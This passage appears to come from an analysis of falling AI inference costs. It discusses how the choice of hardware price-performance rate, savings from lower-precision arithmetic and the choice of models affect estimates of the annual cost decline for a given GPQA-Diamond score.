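Replacing the study's rate with 49% lowers the result by only 4%, so "around three times a year" still holds. The 78% rate changes the result more and fits the study's period better, but it describes newly bought chips. Providers also run older ones, so their average costs probably fell more slowly.

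Neither sales-weighted rate includes the savings from using fewer bits. If a provider switched a model from 8 to 4 bits during the period, the savings appear in the last two rows as algorithmic progress, though the switch also required a chip with fast 4-bit arithmetic. A forecaster who combines these rows with a hardware trend that already includes gains from smaller number formats would count those gains twice.

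The choice of models affects the result far more than the hardware rate does. The 90% interval for the GPQA-Diamond result runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than any hardware rate in the table would produce by itself.
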